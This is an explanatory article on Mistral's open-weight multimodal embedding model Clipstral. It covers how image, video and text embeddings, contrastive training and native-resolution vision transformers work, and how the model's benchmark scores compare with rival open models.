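# Clipstral, Mistral's open model for embedding images, video and text

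## What Mistral released and what an embedding model does

Clipstral is an embedding model. It turns images, short video clips and text in many languages into lists of numbers that a computer can compare by arithmetic. The French company Mistral released it on 30 November 2026 under the formal name Mistral Multimodal Embed. Its 1.24 billion parameters, the numerical values set during training, are divided among networks for still images, video and text. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download those parameters and run it, whether or not the developer publishes the training data.

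Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, along with the inference code (the software that runs the finished model) and a technical report. The weights and code are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The technical report, *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026), starts from real media collections, where pictures and videos vary in size and their descriptions may be long and in many different languages. In the report's own tests, the model ranked first at finding images and videos among open models of up to 4 billion parameters, and second at classifying them.

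An embedding model outputs only a list of numbers, which becomes useful only when other software compares it with another list. The model does not write anything, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Bild- und Videosuche selbst hosten*.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that represents one image, video clip or text. Clipstral's embeddings have 1,024 numbers, whether the input is a thumbnail or a long paragraph. The numbers act as coordinates in a 1,024-dimensional space, where training places items with similar meaning close together.

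A model has to map different kinds of input into the same space for a program to compare them by distance. Hugging Face's *Multimodal Embedding & Reranker Models with Sentence Transformers* defines multimodal embedding models by this property. An image model and a text model trained separately would not share a space, even if each worked well alone. Elastic, a search software company, compares two such models to one network that outputs Spanish and another that outputs English. Both may describe the same thing, but a program that only measures distances can't match their outputs.

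The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

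Suppose an embedding model used vectors of only three numbers, and gave a photo of a dog on a beach the vector (2, 1, 2), the caption "a dog running by the sea" (1, 2, 2), and the caption "a plate of spaghetti" (2, 2, −1). Each vector has length 3, because its squares add up to 9. To compare two vectors, multiply their matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together, which is 9 here. For the photo and the dog caption, the products are 2, 2 and 4, so the result is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the photo and the spaghetti caption, they are 4, 2 and −2, so the result is 4/9, or about 0.44. The dog caption has the higher score, so it is the better description of the photo.

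Doubling every number in a vector doubles its length but doesn't change its direction, so the cosine stays the same. Many systems therefore scale all vectors to length 1 before storing them. The cosine then equals the top of the fraction.

### Search, classification and duplicate removal

Mistral presents search, classification and deduplication as one operation, a lookup of the nearest vectors. The tasks differ in which items make up the collection and which one is the query.

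To search an archive, software first embeds every picture and clip once and stores the vectors in a database. When a user types a sentence or supplies a picture, the model embeds that too, and the database returns the items whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector. Clipstral can embed the archive before anyone types a query because it is a dual encoder, a model with separate networks for visual input and text whose outputs are directly comparable. A reranker, by contrast, scores a query and a candidate together, so it has to run again for every pair.

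The difference in computation is large. To search a million stored images, an embedding model runs once, on the query. The search then computes a million cosines of about a thousand multiplications each, or roughly a billion multiplications in total, which a modern processor can do quickly. Larger collections use a nearest-neighbour index, a data structure that finds the closest vectors without comparing the query with every one.

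In classification, the text descriptions are the collection and each image is a query. A factory that wants to sort photographs of welds can embed just two descriptions, "a photo of a cracked weld" and "a photo of a sound weld". It then embeds each photograph and labels it according to the description with the nearer vector.

To remove duplicates, the software compares the images in the archive with each other. In the three-number example, a recompressed copy of the dog photo might have the embedding (2, 1, 1.9). Its cosine with the original is above 0.999, so a rule that flags every pair above a suitable threshold would catch it. A million images form about 500 billion pairs, so the index is almost necessary for this task.

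### Contrastive training

Two networks with random starting parameters will put a photo and its caption in unrelated places. Contrastive training moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs farther apart. Mistral tags Clipstral as "contrastive" on its model card. The nickname presumably alludes to CLIP, the OpenAI model that made the method standard for images and text.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term, so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset.

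They first trained a network to predict an image's caption word by word, but this scaled badly. A language model with 63 million parameters learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words a caption contained, ignoring their order. Predicting a caption's exact wording is hard because one picture can have many reasonable captions. When the team kept the simpler text encoding but changed the task to picking out which caption belonged to which image, efficiency improved by another factor of four.

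Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions. The two networks embed them, and the software computes the cosine between every image and every caption. Of these N × N cosines, N are for true pairs. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives about 1.07 billion cosines per step, nearly all of them for mismatches. Nobody has to label the mismatches, because every caption in the batch except an image's own is treated as wrong for that image.

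The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For one image it is

loss = −ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where s₊ is the cosine of the image with its own caption, the sum runs over all the captions in the batch including the right one, and τ (tau) is a positive number known as the temperature. The fraction is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into shares that add up to 1. One can read it as the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. A probability near 1 gives a loss near 0.

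In a minimal example, there is one right caption with a cosine of 0.30, one wrong caption with a cosine of 0.10, and a temperature of 0.07, CLIP's value at the start of training. Dividing the cosines by the temperature gives 4.29 and 1.43. The exponentials of these are about 72.6 and 4.2, so the right caption's share is 72.6/76.8, or about 95%, and the loss is about 0.056. If the cosines were swapped, the right caption's share would be about 5% and the loss would rise to 2.9. Training adjusts the parameters of both networks to lower the loss.

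The temperature matters because cosines only range from −1 to 1. At a temperature of 1, cosines of 0.30 for the right caption and 0.10 for a wrong one would give the right caption a probability of only 55%, and even a perfect 1 against −1 would give it just 88%. Larger batches lower this probability. With 32,767 wrong captions at 0.10 instead of one, the right caption at 0.30 has a probability of about 0.05% at temperature 0.07, and the loss is 7.5. Reducing the loss requires a wider gap between the cosines or a lower temperature. Radford and colleagues let training adjust the temperature along with everything else, with a floor equivalent to 0.01. At that floor, a gap of 0.20 gives the right caption a probability of more than 99.9%, even in the full batch.

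CLIP's full loss averages two versions of this calculation, one that picks a caption for each image and one that picks an image for each caption. That suits a search model, since people may use text to find images or an image to find text.

Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the softmax unchanged, so training determines the differences between cosines but not their absolute level. A cosine of 0.30 may be an excellent match in one model and a poor one in another, and it does not mean "30% similar". The formula also never compares two images directly. Similar photographs end up close together only because training draws them towards similar captions. Duplicate removal works for this reason, but it may also flag different photographs of the same kind of scene as near-duplicates.

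Radford and colleagues trace CLIP's loss to Sohn's multi-class N-pair loss of 2016. Oord and colleagues popularised it in 2018 as InfoNCE, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to medical images and text in 2020 in a system called ConVIRT. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT. The big change was scale: ConVIRT and its contemporaries had trained on 100,000 to 200,000 images.

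### Zero-shot, top-1 accuracy and recall@1

Sorting welds with two sentences, as above, is zero-shot classification, in which the user describes the classes but supplies no labelled examples. CLIP made the approach credible by matching the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs used to train ResNet-50. An earlier zero-shot system, from 2017, had reached 11.5% accuracy on the same test. The "zero" refers only to labelled examples for the task, so a zero-shot model used to tell dogs from cats may well have been trained on thousands of captioned pictures of dogs.

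Top-1 accuracy is the share of items whose highest-scoring class is the correct one. If a model sorts 500 photographs into ten classes and puts 395 in the right one, its top-1 accuracy is 79%. A photograph counts as an error even if its true class scored a close second.

For search, the corresponding figure is recall@1, or R@1, the share of queries whose first result is correct. If 200 people each search for a picture by describing it, and the right picture comes up first for 156 of them, recall@1 is 78%. Mistral runs each retrieval test in both directions and averages the two scores, so 78% from text to image and 82% from image to text would appear as 80%.

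The two scores come from the same calculation but are not comparable. A random guess is right one time in ten when there are ten classes, but only one time in 5,000 when there are 5,000 pictures. Retrieval tests can also mark a reasonable answer wrong, because a short caption such as "a man on a bicycle" may fit several pictures when the test accepts only one.

### Mistral's earlier embedding models and the case for open weights

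Mistral had sold embeddings for three years before Clipstral. Mistral (2023) introduced Mistral Embed, a general-purpose model for sentences and paragraphs, on 11 December 2023. It accepts about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time and costs $0.10 per million tokens. Mistral (2025) introduced Codestral Embed, a model for computer code, on 28 May 2025. It has the same input limit and costs $0.15 per million tokens. Customers use both models through an API, which lets them send inputs to Mistral's servers and get vectors back. According to Cornelißen, Clipstral is the company's first open embedding model.

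On the day Codestral Embed came out, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explained in *Codestral Embed* why he hesitated to use it. He thought the benchmark results looked great and the price was a good deal, but he objected that the only alternative to the API was an installation on the customer's own premises at a negotiated price. Stored vectors are useful only while their owner has access to the model that produced them, because every new query and document needs a vector from the same model. If Mistral withdrew the API or went out of business, the vectors he had already paid for would become useless.

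The three-number example shows why a substitute model would not help. A second model could be identical to the first except that the third number in every vector has the opposite sign. Its vectors would be (2, 1, −2) for the dog photo, (1, 2, −2) for the dog caption and (2, 2, 1) for the spaghetti caption. The cosines between them would still be 0.89 and 0.44, so the new model would be as good as the first. But when the old stored photo, (2, 1, 2), is compared with the new captions, the dog caption scores 0 and the spaghetti caption 0.89. Training fixes only the angles between vectors, so it does not make two separately trained models use the same coordinates. Further training of the same model can also break compatibility. Elastic gives the example of a text network with 100 million stored embeddings, all of which need recomputing after the network is retrained to work alongside an image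 network.

How much this should worry a buyer depends on the collection. Anyone who still has the original files can embed them again with another model, and for text the bill may be small. A hundred million passages of 500 tokens come to 50 billion tokens, which would cost $7,500 at Codestral Embed's price. Willison writes that his investment "collapses", which is too strong for that case. The word fits better if the originals are gone, or if the archive is years of video that the owner would have to process again. Either way, the owner must also retest the search results and reset any similarity thresholds, because the new model will give different cosine similarities.

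Because Clipstral's weights are downloadable, a company can save its own copy and keep producing compatible vectors even if Mistral drops the model. It should also save the code and pin the version it uses, because the code is in the Hugging Face repository and, as Cornelißen warns, can change with an update.

Willison, though, wanted to pay for a hosted service and keep the weights as insurance, rather than run the model himself. At the start of December 2026 Mistral offered no API for Clipstral, so users had the weights but had to find their own hardware or another host.

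## How Clipstral turns images, video and text into vectors

Clipstral consists of three networks. According to Mistral, the vision transformer, which handles images, has 409 million parameters, the spatio-temporal encoder, which handles the time dimension of video, has 50 million, and the text encoder has 783 million. The text encoder, or text tower, has about 63% of the total, and the other two networks make up the vision tower. Images pass through the vision transformer alone, videos pass through both networks in the vision tower, and text passes only through the text tower. In each case, the output is a vector of 1,024 numbers.

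This split suits search in a large archive, because the larger text network runs only once for each typed query. But it processes pictures and words separately until the final vectors, so Clipstral can't take a photo and a sentence together as one query, as Cornelißen points out. A user can embed the two separately and average the vectors, but averaging can't replace one colour with another. With a photo of a red chair and the words "in blue", the average lands somewhere between red chairs and blue things in general.

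### From pixels to patch tokens

A vision transformer starts by cutting the picture into small squares called patches. Clipstral's are probably 14 pixels wide. Csákány tested the model at sizes from 224 to 1,036 pixels, and both numbers are divisible by 14, while 1,036 is not divisible by 16, the other usual patch size. Although inferred, the 14-pixel figure is a good basis for estimating how much computation an image needs.

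Such a patch has 196 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers. The network multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a patch token, the vector that represents the patch from then on. *UniViTAR* (Qiao, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of vision transformers from the Chinese company Meituan that do much the same job as Clipstral's vision tower. In the smallest, each token has 1,024 numbers.

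At first a token describes only its own square. A token for part of a wheel contains nothing about the car around it. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, mixes information between tokens. The network computes three vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. (This query has nothing to do with a search query.) The new content of token i is a weighted average of all the values:

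newᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the first sum runs over all tokens j and the one in the denominator over all tokens m. The fraction is the same softmax function as in the contrastive loss, so the weights add up to 1, and each token takes in the most from tokens whose keys best match its query. A small network then processes each token separately. The attention step and this network together form a layer, and the smallest UniViTAR model has 24 layers.

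After the last layer, an embedding model still has to reduce hundreds or thousands of tokens to a single vector. UniViTAR averages them and multiplies the average by another learned matrix, which places the result in the same space as text vectors. A full-HD photograph has about 6.2 million colour values and Clipstral's embedding has 1,024 numbers, so the embedding has to leave out nearly everything in the picture. When tokens are averaged, a detail that fills one of 5,000 patches contributes only 1/5,000 of the average, unless earlier layers have spread it to other tokens.

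### Images at their own size and shape

Many image models accept only one input size, often a square of 224 or 384 pixels. Software usually shrinks a picture until its shorter side fits, then crops the longer side. A video still of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels shrinks to 398 × 224, and the crop removes 44% of the scene. A sign 50 pixels wide in the original ends up about 10 pixels wide, narrower than one patch.

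Squashing the whole still into the square keeps the edges of the scene but makes a ball look like an upright oval. Padding the square with blank bars preserves shapes but leaves 44% of the patches blank. Some systems cut a large picture into square tiles and process each one separately. Qiao and colleagues object that tiles often split the main subject and lose the spatial relations between its parts.

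Native-resolution processing keeps the patch size fixed and varies the number of patches. The still from the video becomes a grid of 137 × 77 patches, or 10,549 tokens, after software trims a few pixels from its edges.

A transformer built for one size cannot take such a grid unless it encodes position differently. The attention formula does not depend on where a patch lies, so shuffling the patches would leave the final average the same. The original vision transformer solved this by adding a learned vector to each token, one for every slot in the grid. A model with 256 slots has no vector for slot 257. The same slot can also fall in different places, since slot 17 begins the second row of a grid 16 patches wide but lies in the first row of a grid 137 wide.

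UniViTAR uses two-dimensional rotary position encoding instead. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the patch's column or row. For example, if a query and a key are both (1, 0) before the rotation and the rotation is 10 degrees per column, patches in columns 3 and 5 have their arrows turned by 30 and 50 degrees. The dot product is the cosine of the 20 degrees between them, about 0.94. It is the same for columns 103 and 105, because the difference is still 20 degrees. The score therefore depends on the distance between two patches and not on a slot number, and the same formula works for a grid of any shape.

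Unequal sizes are also inefficient for graphics processors, which work best on regular blocks of numbers. Suppose a batch has three images of 256, 600 and 1,000 patches. Padding them all to 1,000 would take 3,000 slots and leave 38% of them empty. Qiao and colleagues instead join the patches into one sequence of 1,856 tokens and apply a mask, a table that sets the attention weight between tokens of different images to zero, so no information passes between the images.

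The native-resolution training still resizes images. It enlarges or shrinks all the images in a batch, keeping each one's proportions, until their total number of tokens fits a fixed budget. Training covered 64 to about 16,000 tokens per image. A phone photo of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels would make about 61,000 patches, so even a native-resolution model may do better if software shrinks very large pictures first.

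Shrinking an image also saves a lot of computation. With 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel square gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens and a 1,036-pixel square gives 74 × 74 = 5,476, about 21 times as many. Attention compares every token with every token, so the number of pairs rises from about 65,500 to 30 million, or 458 times as many. The rest of the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In a layer where each token is 1,024 numbers, that part takes about 12.6 million multiplications per token, and attention adds about 2,000 per token for every token in the image. In total, each layer does about 39 times as much computation for the larger square. An archive that takes an hour to embed at 224 pixels could take more than a day and a half at 1,036.

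Extra pixels do not always improve accuracy. Qiao and colleagues tested their 0.6-billion-parameter model on ImageNet and on ImageNet-A, a set of harder photographs, at 12 sequence lengths from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose with length, peaked between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens (equivalent to square images 448 to 896 pixels on a side), and then fell. The model consistently did better on images that kept their proportions than on cropped squares with the same token count. At some lengths, it also did better on images rescaled in proportion than on images at their original size.

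In that test, keeping the shape mattered more than keeping every pixel. But ImageNet photographs mostly show one large object, and a collection of street scenes or factory floors might benefit from higher resolution. Csákány reports that Clipstral's accuracy holds from 224 to 1,036 pixels, so moderate shrinking probably has little effect on accuracy for ordinary photographs.

### Sixteen frames and the order of events

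According to Cornelißen, Clipstral uses 16 frames from each clip and was trained on videos of up to about a minute, so longer recordings need splitting. Sixteen frames spread evenly over a minute are about four seconds apart, so a one-second event can fall between two of them and be missing from the embedding.

The simplest way to embed a clip is to embed each frame as a separate image and average the vectors. *MultiVENT* (2023), which introduced a multilingual dataset of videos about events, includes a baseline that does this. It takes 12 frames at 224 × 224 pixels, computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each and averages them. This method works with any image model, but it discards the order of the frames.

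Suppose an image model gives a closed door the vector (2, 0), a half-open door (1, 1) and an open door (0, 2). A clip of the door opening, made up of these three frames, has an average vector of (1, 1). A clip of the door closing has the same frames in reverse, so its average is also (1, 1), and the two clips get the same score for any text query. In this example, a still photo of the half-open door also has the vector (1, 1).

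Clipstral's spatio-temporal encoder applies attention jointly to the patch tokens of all frames. A token at the edge of the door in frame 3 can use information from the tokens around the door in frame 12, so the network can detect which way the edge has moved. This requires each token to encode its frame's position in time, just as it must encode its patch's row and column. Otherwise, the reversed clip would supply the same set of tokens and produce the same vector.

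Joint attention takes a lot of compute. Sixteen frames of 256 patches make 4,096 tokens and about 16.8 million pairs, while attention within each frame separately needs only 16 × 65,536 pairs, or about 1.05 million. At 1,036 pixels, joint attention needs 7.7 billion pairs and separate attention needs 480 million. Joint attention needs 16 times as many pairs at either resolution because there are 16 frames.

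Mistral probably put joint attention in a small, separate network because it takes so much computation. Csákány describes the spatio-temporal encoder as a lightweight extension of the vision transformer, which suggests that the vision transformer first processes each frame separately. Fifty million parameters are enough for about four layers with tokens of 1,024 numbers. If Clipstral has roughly those proportions, most of its layers apply attention only within frames, and only the last few apply the joint attention that takes sixteen times as much computation.

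UniViTAR passes the whole clip through the full network as one long sequence, which takes more compute. It uses 2 to 32 frames and shrinks them if the clip would exceed 16,384 tokens. Qiao and colleagues varied this limit on Kinetics-400, a collection of short clips of human actions. Accuracy rose until the limit reached 10,240 tokens, enough to keep most frames at their original size, and then levelled off.

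Joint attention makes it possible to tell a door opening from a door closing, but the model still has to be trained to do so. A contrastive loss rewards the distinction only if captions for both actions appear in the same batch. Otherwise, the model can find the right clip from the word "door" alone.

Common video tests don't require much sense of order either. Qiao and colleagues ran SigLIP-SO400M, a Google model trained only on still images, on 16 frames per clip. It averaged 67.3% on three action-recognition tests, against 68.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter UniViTAR, which was trained on video. The two models also differ in training data and resolution, so the comparison is rough. Still, the small gap suggests that a single frame is often enough to identify the action, as when a pool indicates swimming. The gap was larger on video retrieval, at 47.5% against 54.9%. Playing some clips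 backwards and checking whether the scores change would help test whether Clipstral recognises the direction of a movement.

### Text of any length

A caption such as "Eine Frau öffnet eine rote Tür" ("A woman opens a red door") first goes through a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words have their own token, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into several. A vocabulary made for English would break German into many short fragments, and might break Thai or Hindi into single characters or even parts of characters. The same sentence would then need many more tokens, each with less meaning.

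Multilingual models therefore need large vocabularies. The tokenizer in the *MultiVENT* baseline has over 250,000 entries. Each entry has a learned vector, and at 1,024 numbers per vector, the vocabulary takes up 256 million parameters. A vocabulary of 131,000 entries would take up 134 million, about a sixth of Clipstral's text tower. Vocabulary size partly explains why a text tower can be almost twice as large as the vision transformer beside it. A large vocabulary adds little to the running time, because the software only looks up one vector for each token.

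The text tower then applies attention to the word tokens, much as the vision transformer does to patches, and outputs one vector. Training on captions in many languages brings the German sentence's vector close to that of a picture of a woman at a red door. The *MultiVENT* baseline learned to do this from LAION-5B, a web collection with captions in more than 100 languages. Cornelißen notes that Mistral gives no list of languages for Clipstral.

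Text length has been a stricter limit for most encoders. Mistral says most open encoders have limits between 32 and 77 tokens. CLIP's limit is 77 and SigLIP's is 64. Seventy-seven tokens is three or four sentences, and software cuts off any text past the limit. The captions in DOCCI, a set of about 5,000 photographs with detailed descriptions, average 142 tokens, so CLIP loses almost half of a typical caption.

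Clipstral accepts text of any length, but a model that accepts a long caption may still make little use of most of it. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found this in CLIP-type models in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*. They took the first two sentences of each DOCCI caption, about 47 tokens on average, and put copies of "This is a photo." in front, which moved the useful words further back without adding information about the picture. Retrieval got worse in all four models tested, and much worse in SigLIP and SigLIP 2, even with one or two copies. With five copies, some captions must have exceeded SigLIP's 64-token limit, but truncation can't explain much of the drop after one copy.

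Swapping the two sentences also lowered all four models' scores, with SigLIP 2 falling the most, by 8.5 percentage points. The team then tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that was trained further on long captions and accepts up to 248 tokens. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of the full captions lowered its retrieval score by 9.7 points, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1. The swap is a better measure of the bias because it keeps all the information in the caption, whereas deleting a sentence removes information and would lower any model's score.

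The bias comes from how people and language models write captions. They usually open a long description with a summary, such as "a lively street market in daylight", and then give the details. Among 256 random photographs, the summary is nearly always enough to identify the right one. The contrastive loss is then already small, so learning from the remaining sentences can reduce it only slightly. Long-CLIP's average cosine similarity between a DOCCI photo and its caption was slightly higher for the summary alone (0.320) than for the full text (0.308).

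Lavoie and colleagues reduced the bias by changing the captions without changing the network. Long-CLIP trains on each full caption and on its summary sentence. They replaced the summary with a random selection of the other sentences, in random order, and often put blank tokens in front so that later positions got more training. Training took three passes over 1.2 million images on four GPUs.

On DOCCI, Long-CLIP ranked the right photo first for 71.4% of captions. Longer training alone raised this to 75.2%, and dropping the summary sentence raised it to 80.9%. Random selection made almost no difference, and the blank tokens lowered the score to 79.7%, although they improved retrieval with short captions. On Urban1k, a set of 1,000 city scenes, dropping the summary sentence raised the score even more, from 82.7% to 92.6%.

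The CLIP-based model now lost 3.5 points instead of 9.7 when the first and fourth sentences were swapped. Versions of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 trained in the same way still lost 6.1 and 6.5 points, so part of the bias from their original training on short captions remained.

These experiments came before Clipstral, so they don't show whether it has the same weakness. Its lead in long-caption retrieval doesn't show this either, because captions in the usual tests open with a summary, and a model can do well on them while largely ignoring the end. Reordering the sentences in a few hundred captions would show how strong the effect is. Until someone tries that, it is sensible to put the most descriptive sentence first, especially in catalogue texts that would otherwise open with a brand name or an order number.

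### Training for images, video and native resolution

Clipstral learned by contrastive training, but nobody can read the data or the order of the training stages off the downloaded weights. UniViTAR is useful here as a worked case of how to train a vision tower for native resolution and video at a bearable cost. Qiao and colleagues divided the work into four stages:

| Stage | Input | Image size | Samples | What training changes |
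|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 224 × 224 | 12 billion | Vision network |
| 2 | Images | 224 × 224 | 1 billion | Vision and text networks |
| 3 | Images | Native | 1 billion | Vision network |
| 4 | Images and video | Native | 0.7 billion | Vision network |

Nearly nine tenths of the samples are small square images, which use only 256 tokens each. In the first stage, the team also dropped half of the patches at random. Many samples are repeats, since the image collection has about 1.08 billion pictures.

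The vision network starts from random weights, while the text network is a pretrained LLaMA language model. For the first 8 billion samples, the vision network also learns to imitate DINOv2, an image model from Meta. This speeds up early learning, but the team then turned it off because imitating another image model is a different goal from matching captions. Training uses SigLIP's contrastive loss, which classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, instead of applying a softmax over the whole batch as CLIP does.

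Training at native resolution comes late because a model trained on small square images adapts quickly to other sizes. The third stage improved image classification, as expected, and also greatly improved video classification before the model had trained on any video. Qiao and colleagues attribute the video gain to training on sequences of varying length. The fourth stage, with 65 million video clips and 630 million images, raised the video scores further and left the image scores about the same.

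In a smaller trial, with 100 million images and 10 million video clips, the model also did better when each batch held only images or only clips than when batches mixed the two. Scores were higher on all four tests, by 0.8 points on ImageNet, 2.7 on ImageNet-A, 2.2 on Kinetics-400 and 2.5 on UCF101, another set of action clips. One plausible reason is that a mixed batch makes the contrastive task too easy. If a caption plainly describes a video, the model can reject every still image in the batch without knowing much about its content.

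More varied training data also improves results. The team trained one model for one pass over a billion images and another for ten passes over 100 million of them, so both processed a billion samples. The first averaged 64.2% on six ImageNet-type tests, and the second averaged 60.8%.

UniViTAR's training recipe could not have produced all of Clipstral, though. Its image and video collections have only English captions, and the text network trains on image-caption pairs in just one of the four stages. A model that matches pictures with text in many languages needs multilingual captions or some other link between the languages. It can still rank pictures well for English queries but poorly for queries in a language that was rare in its training data.

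## How Clipstral scored against other open models

Mistral tested Clipstral and 14 other open-weight models on 37 benchmarks, which are collections of images or videos with known right answers. Clipstral's first places in retrieval and second places in classification were mostly decided by a few percentage points, so details of the test could affect the rankings.

### The test protocol

Google made six of the 14 rival models, Meta made four, and Nvidia and the Chinese company Alibaba made two each. Csákány counts 13 in the technical report's abstract because that comparison is limited to models with up to 4 billion parameters. The limit excludes only Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which has 8.14 billion parameters and beats Clipstral at retrieval. The next largest, Meta's MetaCLIP 2-bigG, has 3.63 billion.

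Mistral tested every model with the same zero-shot protocol. This makes the scores easier to compare than those in the developers' own papers, because developers differ in how they prepare images and phrase class descriptions.

The tests used four resolutions between 224 and 1,036 pixels. They also used different transforms, which fit a picture to the network by cropping, squashing or padding it. For each model, Mistral published the score from the best combination.

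Picking the best setting on the test data makes every score slightly too high. Suppose a model finds the right picture for 75% of queries in the long run, whatever the resolution. In a test of 1,000 queries, chance typically moves its score by about 1.4 points, the standard error σ. Anyone who measures it at four resolutions and keeps the highest score will overstate its accuracy, on average, by about

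1.03 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the chance errors at different resolutions. If the errors were independent, ρ would be 0 and the overstatement 1.4 points. But all four runs use the same pictures and queries, so the errors are strongly correlated. With ρ at 0.9, the overstatement is about 0.45 points. It falls to about 0.15 if the tester picks one setting for a whole group of nine such benchmarks, because chance errors partly cancel in the average. If the tester picks a setting for each benchmark separately, it stays at 0.45. Mistral's description of its charts fits either method.

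All the models got the same treatment, so most of this error cancels in comparisons between them. Still, a gap of a few tenths of a point is too small to rank two models.

The protocol also hides how much a model's scores vary between settings. A model that scores 80% at all four resolutions would appear in the charts at 80%, and so would one that scores 80%, 76%, 70% and 61% as the pictures get larger. Someone using the second model can shrink every picture first, but only after finding out that it helps. Leaving out these drops favours Clipstral's rivals, some of which, according to Mistral, lose accuracy at high resolution.

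### Scores in the four task groups

The table gives the average score in each group. Where Mistral published two scores for a model, it shows the higher one.

| Model | Parameters | Image retrieval | Video retrieval | Image classification | Video classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipstral | 1.24B | 80.2% | 64.0% | 79.2% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 2.13B | 77.5% | 61.9% | outside top five | 57.8% |
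| PE-Core-G (Meta) | 2.42B | outside top five | 60.9% | 81.6% | 55.1% |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 (Google) | 0.44B | 75.8% | 61.0% | outside top five | outside top five |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 8.14B | above Clipstral | above Clipstral | not above Clipstral | above Clipstral |

The retrieval figures are recall@1, the share of searches in which the correct result comes first. The top five are the best models with up to 4 billion parameters. Clipstral would put a wrong result first in 198 of 1,000 image searches, compared with 225 for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 1,000 video searches, the figures would be 360 and 381. A user probably wouldn't notice the difference in an afternoon, but would over many searches.

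The next three models in image retrieval were EmbeddingGemma 2 at 75.8%, Nvidia's C-RADIOv4-H at 75.6% and MetaCLIP 2-bigG at 75.5%. MetaCLIP 2-bigG scored slightly lower than EmbeddingGemma 2 despite having eight times as many parameters.

Alibaba's own tests suggest that the larger Qwen model would beat Clipstral by roughly three points in both image and video retrieval. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, measured both sizes of the Qwen model on MMEB-V2, a collection of 78 datasets. The larger model led the smaller by 5.4 points in image retrieval and 4.8 in video retrieval. Similar margins on Mistral's benchmarks would give it about 83% and 67%. In image classification, Mistral names PE-Core-G as the only larger model ahead of Clipstral, so Cornelißen's unqualified statement that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model does better is not true there.

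Clipstral's second place in image classification is also less secure than its first places. It trails PE-Core-G by 2.4 points and is effectively tied with MetaCLIP 2-bigG, which scored 79.1%, only 0.1 points lower.

In its summary, Mistral describes Clipstral as "outperforming larger models" in both retrieval and classification. Eight of the 14 rivals are larger than Clipstral, but only one of them beat it in image classification and two in video classification. Mistral's claim is therefore true of most larger models but misleading about the best ones. Csákány more accurately ranks Clipstral second, behind models 1.7 to 2 times as large (the smaller Qwen model in video and PE-Core-G in images). With the larger Qwen model included, Clipstral is third in video classification.

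Clipstral's combination of first and second places is more impressive than either result alone, because it is hard to do well at both retrieval and classification. In one stage of training their 2-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues taught it to imitate a reranker's scores. Image retrieval rose from 72.4% to 78.8%, but image classification fell from 71.2% to 61.8%. They then merged the parameters from before and after that stage. This brought classification back up to 70.3%, but retrieval dropped to 74.8%, losing most of its gain.

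### How instructions change the order

Qwen3-VL-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma 2 each have two scores in Mistral's charts because they accept an instruction, a text prefix that specifies the task the vector is for. In the Qwen model, the instruction comes before the picture or text. Each token can use information from the tokens before it, so the instruction affects the picture's tokens. The embedding comes from one extra token at the end. A photo of a baseball player can therefore have different vectors depending on whether the instruction is to find a caption or name the sport. If the user gives no instruction, the default is "Represent the user's input."

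Mistral's announcement gives five pairs of scores, labeled "general-purpose instructions" and "task-tuned instructions". The table below treats the higher score in each pair as the task-tuned one, which is almost certainly correct. Read literally, the announcement's order matches the higher scores with the general-purpose label, which would mean that tailoring the instruction to the task made the results worse every time. This is very unlikely, since a tester whose tailored instruction did worse could go back to the general one.

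| Model | Task | General-purpose | Task-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | Image retrieval | 74.4% | 77.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | Video retrieval | 61.2% | 61.9% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | Video classification | 54.7% | 57.8% | 3.1 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Image retrieval | 73.8% | 75.8% | 2.0 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Video retrieval | 59.4% | 61.0% | 1.6 |

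Clipstral scored 57.0% in video classification. The Qwen model scored 0.8 points higher with a task-tuned instruction and 2.3 points lower with a general-purpose one. The lower score is also slightly behind PE-Core-G's 55.1%. Csákány's ranking uses the higher Qwen score, which is less favorable to Clipstral. In retrieval, Clipstral leads the models of up to 4 billion parameters whichever Qwen instruction is used.

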